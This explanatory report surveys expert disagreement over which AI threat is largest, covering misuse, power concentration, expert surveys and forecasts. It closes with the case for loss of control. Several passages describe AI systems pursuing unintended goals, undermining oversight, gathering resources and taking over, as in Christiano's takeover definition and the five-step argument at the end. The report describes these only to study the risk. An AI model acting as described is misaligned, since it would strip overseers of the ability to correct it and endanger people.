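# Which AI threat is largest: why experts disagree, and how the dispute bears on present harms

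## What "largest threat" means and which harms are agreed

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people. Fraudsters use it to clone voices, propagandists to write their material, and criminals to break into computers. Governments and companies use it to watch people, and some automated decisions put minorities at a disadvantage. Few experts on AI risk deny any of this, but they disagree widely about which threat would be the largest if AI went on developing without further safeguards.

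TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) presents two different answers. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human. He expects that building it with present methods would end in catastrophe. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks people exaggerate the danger of an AI takeover. He considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger because he expects people to get their information through AI.

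Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarises a panel that WIRED assembled in November 2026, whose members named different threats. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, warned about AI in the operation of nuclear systems. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND, warned about pathogens. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expected AI to give cyberattackers a temporary lead over defenders, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, spoke of concentrated power. Most of the panel nevertheless agreed that protective measures are falling behind the technology. In private, however, almost all the people who build AI name a killer pathogen as their biggest worry, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

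ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) shows the same split. Every analyst interviewed accepted that AI could do substantial harm in some way, but they disagreed sharply about how likely AI is to escape human oversight and kill on a vast scale. Some of this disagreement is factual, and some arises because people use the word "largest" in at least four ways.

### The classes of threat

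*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an official classification of AI risks. Governments launched the review after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 experts guided it. It sorts risks into three categories by how the harm comes about. Malicious use covers scams and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control. Systemic risks arise from the wide deployment of AI across society, and include two harms, disruption of the labour market and damage to people's capacity to form and act on their own judgements. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap.

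Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm, which at its worst could mean an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack on a power grid. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that many AI researchers see the danger in misuse, not in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) suddenly turning on humanity.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. It is more likely when AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. In a small example given by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference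 during training.

Power concentration means that a small group gains lasting economic, political or military dominance through AI. It has no chapter in the 2026 review, and Bengio, who chaired that work, complained in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that such questions get less attention than they deserve. Gradual disempowerment is slower and can happen without malicious intent. People lose influence as AI replaces the labour and participation that institutions depend on. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar process, "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for important decisions. But their chapter on loss of control deals with the active kind, in which AI systems undermine oversight.

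Finally, some experts think the largest threat is already here, and that it consists of present harms growing as AI spreads.

### The harms that experts agree on

The agreed near-term harms are those that most experts in every camp accept as present or imminent. On fraud, Bengio and colleagues cite executives who authorised transfers of millions after scammers used cloned voices or deepfakes (fabricated recordings or videos) to imitate someone they trusted. On disinformation, they quote an AI developer that caught a set of accounts trying to generate content for a covert influence operation. On cybercrime, they cite a ransomware group that deployed a data-destroying script that a language model probably wrote. They also describe an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work, according to the developer whose models the attacker used.

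Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* gives facial recognition as an example of a privacy harm, because tracking individuals limits basic freedoms. A Nature editorial, summarised in Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*, refers to discrimination as "biased decision-making". A typical case would be a hiring program that scores minority applicants below others with the same qualifications.

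The 2026 review omits privacy and bias because Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had already covered both subjects.

The Noema essay and the Nature editorial both object to talk of extinction, but some people who warn of extinction also recognise harms on the list. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the best-known warning of extinction. In it, the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks that the world has to grapple with at the same time as the risk of extinction.

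Experts disagree about what will happen next. Bengio and colleagues report "a high degree of convergence" on core findings among their contributors, who still differ on how fast capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether present safeguards will be enough. They disagree most about loss of control. Some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to three uncertainties: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people, and where people will deploy them.

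Experts also disagree about biological weapons. One AI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, but some specialists argue that a novice would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out the work. For cyberattacks, it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same AI tools. Economists disagree about jobs largely because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. The review's evidence stops at December 2025, so its judgement that current systems could not bring about loss of control predates the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026.

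### Four meanings of "largest"

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, which leaves open how to combine them. A person who calls a threat the largest may mean that it is the most likely, that it would be the worst if it happened, that it has the greatest expected harm (its probability multiplied by its severity), or that it is the most likely to pass some threshold, such as a million deaths.

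An invented example shows how far these can diverge. None of the numbers below describes a real threat.

| Invented threat | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Chance of more than 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2 million | 600,000 | 30% |
| B | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million | 1% |
| C | 100% | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0% |

C is the most likely. B is the worst if it happens and has the greatest expected harm, more than 130 times that of A. A is the most likely to kill more than a million people. Three experts could accept every number in the table and name three different threats as the largest.

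If the probability of B is only 0.001%, its expected deaths fall to 80,000 and A ranks first on expected harm. The two threats are equal when B's probability is 0.0075%, or about 1 in 13,000. So two people who put B at 1% and at 20% disagree about its probability but both rank it first. The ranking depends on the order of magnitude of that probability, which is hard to establish for an event without precedent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that no scientific method exists for working out the odds of AI killing off humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, has offered a figure of 10–20% but describes such estimates as "gut feeling".

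The size of B is also debatable. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Anyone who also counts the future generations that would never live will put the loss far above 8 billion, and will rank B as the largest threat even at much lower probabilities. Axios found that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

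People in the debate use all of these meanings, usually without saying which one they mean. AI leaders told Axios that they worry most about a pathogen. Axios calls that scenario plausible but not likely, so their answer makes sense only if severity counts. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that the media hype around existential risk "is disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". He was judging the risk by probability, and by that measure an unlikely threat deserves little attention, however severe it would be.

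The threshold meaning is common in research. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announces a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds where experts see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The study defined an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. A long wave of cybercrime could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone, so a high probability of "catastrophe" in this sense is little evidence that mass death is likely. The wording of the question also changed which threat came first. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that dangerous capabilities, such as self-improvement and autonomy, led when the experts estimated the probability of catastrophe. When they picked their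 top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

Any ranking of threats also needs to specify a time period. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent voice on AI safety, considers human misuse the higher risk for the next year or two. His fears of extinction concern later, more capable systems. If one interviewer asked him about 2027 and another about 2040, his answers could look like a disagreement between two experts.

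Calling one threat the largest also requires an assumption about safeguards. This report assumes unchecked AI, meaning AI that people develop and deploy with no AI-specific safeguards beyond those now in place. Some of the analysts who spoke to ABC News called a loss-of-control disaster likely if the industry fails to impose adequate safeguards. Someone who holds that view could still think the disaster unlikely overall if they trust the industry to act.

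### Why "near-term" does not mean "agreed"

Catastrophe is disputed in a way the present harms are not. That dispute now covers the near term, because several of the forecasts are short. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans at more than 10% over the next decade, as Prothom Alo reports. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade does not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. By contrast, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees "zero chance AI will end the world by 2030", as quoted in Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration*.

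Experts agree more on which harms AI is causing now than on how large those harms are. Disinformation is the clearest example. In one experiment with 8,221 participants, cited by Bengio and colleagues, AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its claims by about 21 percentage points, nearly as much as real covert propaganda did. There is less evidence of such influence outside experiments. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, and when AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little sign that people had shared the material widely. This may be because getting propaganda in front of people has always been harder than writing it.

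Other present harms are just as hard to measure. Cyberattacks have increased, but better detection could account for some of the rise. Victims of AI-enabled fraud are often too embarrassed to report it. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, while other research found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This evidence is too mixed to count job loss among the agreed harms, though people often mention it alongside fraud or discrimination. Unlike Threat C in the invented example, no real present harm comes with an exact count of deaths, so comparing the expected harm of present and future threats involves uncertainty about both.

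### From the extinction statement to September 2026

The public dispute took its present shape in 2023, when Elon Musk and many others signed a letter in March seeking a pause in AI development. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it; leaders from Meta did not. The statement gave no probability and did not rank AI above other dangers, and its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledged a "broad spectrum" of urgent AI risks. Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Attention later shifted towards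 AI's opportunities, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regretted in an essay of January 2026. He found much of the earlier doom talk exaggerated but judged the world "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In July more than 1,000 technology workers asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, and in August Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that the bigger danger was a single company or government concentrating control. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Others had said much the same for years, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, but this time the public listened. Within about a week Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had also issued warnings. Huang called predictions of an AI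 apocalypse "complete nonsense", and President Trump dismissed the fear of rogue AI as a hoax.

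## What surveys of experts show

Surveys can show roughly how many experts hold each view, which quotations from prominent people cannot, but the results depend heavily on whom the researchers ask and how they word the question. Misinformation can therefore rank first in one survey and weapons in another, even if no expert has changed their mind.

### Severity ratings for 24 risks

The most detailed comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the Delphi study that set its threshold for catastrophe at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In the study, 272 experts in 37 countries judged 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. There were three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

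Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their own database or on the recommendation of other experts, and 163 of them took part. Another 109 came through professional networks or put themselves forward on a public form. About 45% worked at universities, and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that the panel included risk managers from large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and government policymakers. All the participants had chosen to work on AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may be more worried than AI experts in general.

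Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each one they spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so an expert who put 20 points on the top level was giving a 20% chance of catastrophe. Besides deaths and financial losses, that level covered intangible harms such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for a business-as-usual scenario, which corresponds to unchecked AI, and again for a scenario with practical mitigations, which lowered the expected severity of every risk. Under business as usual, these five risks had the highest average severity:

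| Risk | Experts in that field | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

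"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-copying, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate use by people. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to stay ahead. "False information" means errors that AI spreads unintentionally, since deliberate disinformation has its own category.

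The order of these five is uncertain. Their average severities differ by at most 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the intervals for their estimated chances all include 17% and 18%. These intervals reflect only how much the averages might shift with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the whole panel might be from the truth.

The categories also fit the larger dispute poorly. Loss of control has no category of its own. The closest is misalignment, to which the panel gave about a 17% chance of catastrophe. But dangerous capabilities also covers part of the worry about both rogue AI and terrorists, so two experts could give it the same high score even if one mainly fears rogue AI and the other mainly fears terrorists.

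Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely by 2030, but they are not independent, because one event or trend could drive several of them at once.

Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it tenfold after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that every year. Ordinary harms could reach even the higher threshold. One panel member doubted that practical measures could keep losses from discriminatory AI much below $20 billion a year, a rate at which they would total $100 billion in five years. The scale puts permanent authoritarian rule across the world at the same level, though Saeri and colleagues concede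 that it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and an 18% chance from power centralization may therefore refer to outcomes of very different severity.

All 272 experts also saw the full list of 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of the panel), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). "Loss of consensus reality" means that personalised falsehoods leave people without shared facts. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have drawn about 12.5% of the panel. Weapons and cyberattacks drew a little over twice that share, but nearly three-quarters of the panel did not choose that risk.

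Grouping the risks differently might have changed which one came first. Experts worried about public knowledge could choose among several similar categories. If Saeri and colleagues had merged disinformation with loss of consensus reality, between 22.1% and 43.7% of the panel would have chosen the combined category, depending on how many people had picked both, and it would probably have come first. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. Perhaps experts respond more to vivid risks outside their own field, or care about harms that the severity scale does not capture well.

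After three rounds, the panel's typical severity scores clustered around "substantial", a level that covers up to 99 deaths or losses of $1 million to $100 million. The experts still disagreed most sharply about how likely catastrophe is, especially from misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which, unlike cybercrime, have no record to extrapolate from. On misalignment, they disagreed even after reading each other's reasons. One expected that by 2030 AI could carry out a week or two of engineering work alone and sustain attacks on critical infrastructure. Another replied that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm would come from the human values built into it.

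### What AI researchers worry about most

Most AI researchers do not specialise in risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) examined whether this wider group shares the fears that dominate public debate. Their team at University College London emailed 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had recently published AI papers, between 20 June and 22 July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while the analysed responses amount to about 4.3% of the people invited. The low response rate may have biased the results, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer.

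When the researchers chose from a list of possible negative effects, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The British public had picked the same three in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. The public's next worry was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people. The researchers were a global sample, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no large differences between those based in Britain and the rest. Researchers and the public disagreed much more about the benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

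This is good evidence that concern about the agreed near-term harms extends well beyond campaigners and specialists in AI ethics. It is weaker evidence about which threat is largest, because the list covered which harms AI could cause, not how severe they would be.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by theme. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues highlighted this figure in their abstract, writing that "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks", and presented it as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term dangers.

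The figure is correct but covers only answers labelled as existential risk. Related themes had their own labels, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to 12.0%. That total is an upper limit, because each answer could carry up to three labels, and someone who wrote about losing control of a superintelligent system might be counted more than once. Some answers also do not belong in the total. One typical answer under "advanced AI" was "I think the most interesting one is AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. The share of researchers whose greatest worry is an AI system beyond human control is therefore between roughly 3% and 12%.

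Karanam makes a similar point in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* She did most of the sorting, and she writes that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. She still concludes that such fears are a small part of researchers' concerns. The wider count supports her, because even at 12%, at least 88% of researchers had a different greatest worry.

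The leading answer, malicious use, is harder to interpret than the 3%. Karanam found that few of the people who mentioned misuse described a particular use. A researcher who feared voice-cloning scams and one who feared an engineered pathogen could both have written that bad people will misuse AI, and both would count towards malicious use. The survey therefore cannot show whether researchers worry more about fraud or about weapons, which differ enormously in scale. Answers about power, like those about loss of control, were split among several categories. Concentration of power drew 3.9%, commercial motives 3.2% and the conduct of technology companies 2.1%, for a combined total of up to 9.2%.

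Knowing which threat worries someone most also doesn't tell us how probable they think it is. A researcher might put the probability of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation, because it is happening now, because they can do something about it, or because they distrust their own estimate. Another might worry most about an outcome they consider very unlikely. The 3.4% is the share of people who gave a particular answer, so it isn't comparable to a 3% or 5% probability of extinction.

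Answers varied with expectations about AI. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable. About 5% of them worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. The survey dates from mid-2024, and two years of rapid progress since then may have changed what many researchers expect.

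### Forecasts of catastrophe and of smaller disasters

Forecasts of defined events are easier to compare than worries. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts about AI every month. The organisers also put the panel's ninth set of questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results, which date from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

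The panel considered disasters of two very different sizes. The smaller was an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put its probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

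In the larger disaster, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, within five years. For this disaster, the answers depended on how fast AI advances. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by then. Experts used the same two scenarios to forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025.

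| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Experts forecast that rapid AI progress would make the catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, but would raise cybercrime losses by only about half. An expert's view of the largest threat may therefore depend most on how quickly they expect AI to improve. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of all risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Forecasters also disagreed about whether a disaster would grow so large, because some expected earlier accidents to frighten governments into acting.

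Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian today. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected that number to stay at about two through 2040 if they made no assumption about AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, however, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Experts who gave higher numbers argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

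In the rapid scenario, the median expert considers a serious retreat of democracy by 2040 several times as likely as an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Of these two threats, the political one therefore ranks first by probability but second by deaths.

These forecasts are much less alarming than the Delphi figures, and much of the gap comes from their different thresholds. A catastrophe on the scale of 800 million deaths is hundreds of times larger than one that kills a million people. The financial threshold is even easier to reach. In the slow scenario, the experts expected losses reported to the FBI to be $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Those three years alone total $106 billion in one country, although AI would cause only part of the losses.

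Yet the thresholds do not explain all of the difference between the surveys. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if the smaller disaster happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Combined with their forecasts for 2050, this implies a probability by 2031 of roughly 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The Delphi panel gave a probability of 21.5% to a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold was a million deaths and the forecasters' was only 50. The comparison is rough, because the Delphi study also counted losses that build up over five years and harms to rights and democracy. Even so, its panel was probably more pessimistic than the forecasters.

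That would fit an older pattern noted by Saeri and colleagues, in which specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In a 2022 tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, the median AI expert put human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For the smaller disaster in 2026, however, the superforecasters gave the higher figure. Their 2022 scepticism about human extinction evidently does not extend to AI accidents and attacks in general.

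### The 5% estimate and its critics

The best-known number in the debate, a 5% chance of extinction, comes from an older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gathered answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. They asked some of them for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates.

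Other respondents received slightly different wordings, one of which asked only about extinction or disempowerment resulting from human inability to control AI. That event is narrower than extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was 10%, twice as high. Grace and colleagues assigned the wordings at random, so the most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control made the danger easier to imagine. The estimates are therefore rough expressions of concern rather than measurements.

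Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of the researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" were highest for these five:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes false information easy to spread | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
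| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven scenarios by how many respondents expressed extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh. They note that people may find a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that they cannot separate these reasons using their data.

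The survey behind the 5% figure also puts misinformation at the top, and the UCL researchers put disinformation among the leading harms, so the two surveys conflict much less than their headlines suggest. However, even if only a tenth of the 5% represented extinction, the chance would be 0.5% and the expected toll 40 million deaths. Respondents who believed that and still worried more about misinformation either were not ranking threats by expected deaths or did not take their own estimates at face value.

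Critics object to how the survey frames its subject. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them are written from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions name no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the six venues include none of the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics pointed to funding from organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. O'Donovan and colleagues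 add that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers several of these points in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people worried about extinction had little reason to volunteer more often than others. About 15% of those invited took part, many of them for a payment, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. Her best argument is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject cannot have produced that figure on their own.

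This reply deals well with the suspicion that alarmed people flooded the survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows the effect of such flooding in an audience at Harvard University that answered an adapted version of the same question. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range before it began. The wording and the date also differed, but a gap that large probably has a good deal to do with who attended.

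Grace's reply is a weaker answer to Dietterich's other complaint, that most respondents were not carrying out a careful analysis of risk. Including people who had hardly thought about the subject rules out one kind of bias, but their answers are unlikely to rest on careful analysis. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many AI experts know little about the core concepts of AI safety. Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough, but values them for disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The survey is convincing on that point, since between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparable loss of human power. In the same survey, 55% also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

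### Disagreement among specialists

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, with answers from 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers they had invited. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to judge how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by a single superintelligent system, a gradual slide in which AI pursues measurable targets at the expense of what people value, a war that AI had made worse, and deliberate misuse. The researchers disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates.

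Two people can agree that AI might destroy humanity's prospects and still disagree about whether a machine, a government or a slow economic process would do it. Dividing experts into two camps, one worried about extinction and one about present harms, is therefore too simple. The disagreement matters in practice because a safeguard against rogue AI may do nothing to stop a government that uses obedient AI to stay in power.

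Experts' own fields probably account for some of the variety in their answers. On WIRED's panel of ten experts, for instance, the biologist warned about pathogens and a computer scientist warned about cyberattacks. Both know in detail how an attack in their own field might work, which makes it easier to picture than a disaster in another field. But some of the pattern may reflect how the magazine chose its panel, since an editor who invites a biologist to discuss AI risk can expect an answer about biology. Yoshua Bengio does not fit the pattern, since he is a computer scientist who warned about concentrated power.

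## The case for loss of control over AI systems

Few AI researchers name loss of control as their greatest worry, but some who do developed the methods behind today's systems. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and in November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. He opened them by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

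Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if everyone survived, he would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination, so it could be an existential catastrophe without causing extinction.

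La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, found it terrifying that this might happen within 18 months and planned to tell a group of government leaders so. In an earlier interview, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he compared current AI to a cute tiger cub. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, considers today's models low-risk, but Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes him as saying "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

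Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the most pessimistic of the group. They argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Gioino (2026) reports that Soares has not paid into his retirement account for a decade.

Their estimates cover different events and periods. Two of Christiano's come from a podcast interview that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026).

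| Person and date | Event | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction within 30 years | 10–20% | La Nouvelle Tribune |
| Hinton, July 2025 | Catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years | 20% | Digital Watch |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within 10 years | Over 10% | Outlook India |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within 3 years | 15% | La Nouvelle Tribune |
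| Christiano, November 2026 | Loss of control within 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% | thezvi |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence within 1 year, if nobody slows down | About 33% | thezvi |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover, if developers build AI as fast as they can | About 50% | Christiano |
| Soares, October 2026 | Humanity has less than 10 years left | Over 50% | Gioino |

The 50% figure is closest to an estimate of the risk from unchecked AI. Christiano hopes the real risk is much lower because he does not expect developers to go at full speed, but he calls it "exceptionally high" even with realistic government responses.

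Christiano and Hinton both consider all such figures subjective. Hinton uses them mainly to show that the danger is serious, saying in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Other estimates are even further apart. Axios lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei for a "catastrophic outcome". Yann LeCun calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

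### The argument in five steps

The people in the table would word the argument differently, but most versions include these claims:

1. AI systems come to exceed people at most tasks.
2. Training rewards the systems for high scores, not for doing what their developers intended.
3. Many goals give a system reason to keep its options open and gather resources.
4. People cannot reliably detect or correct the fault.
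5. The outcome is irreversible.

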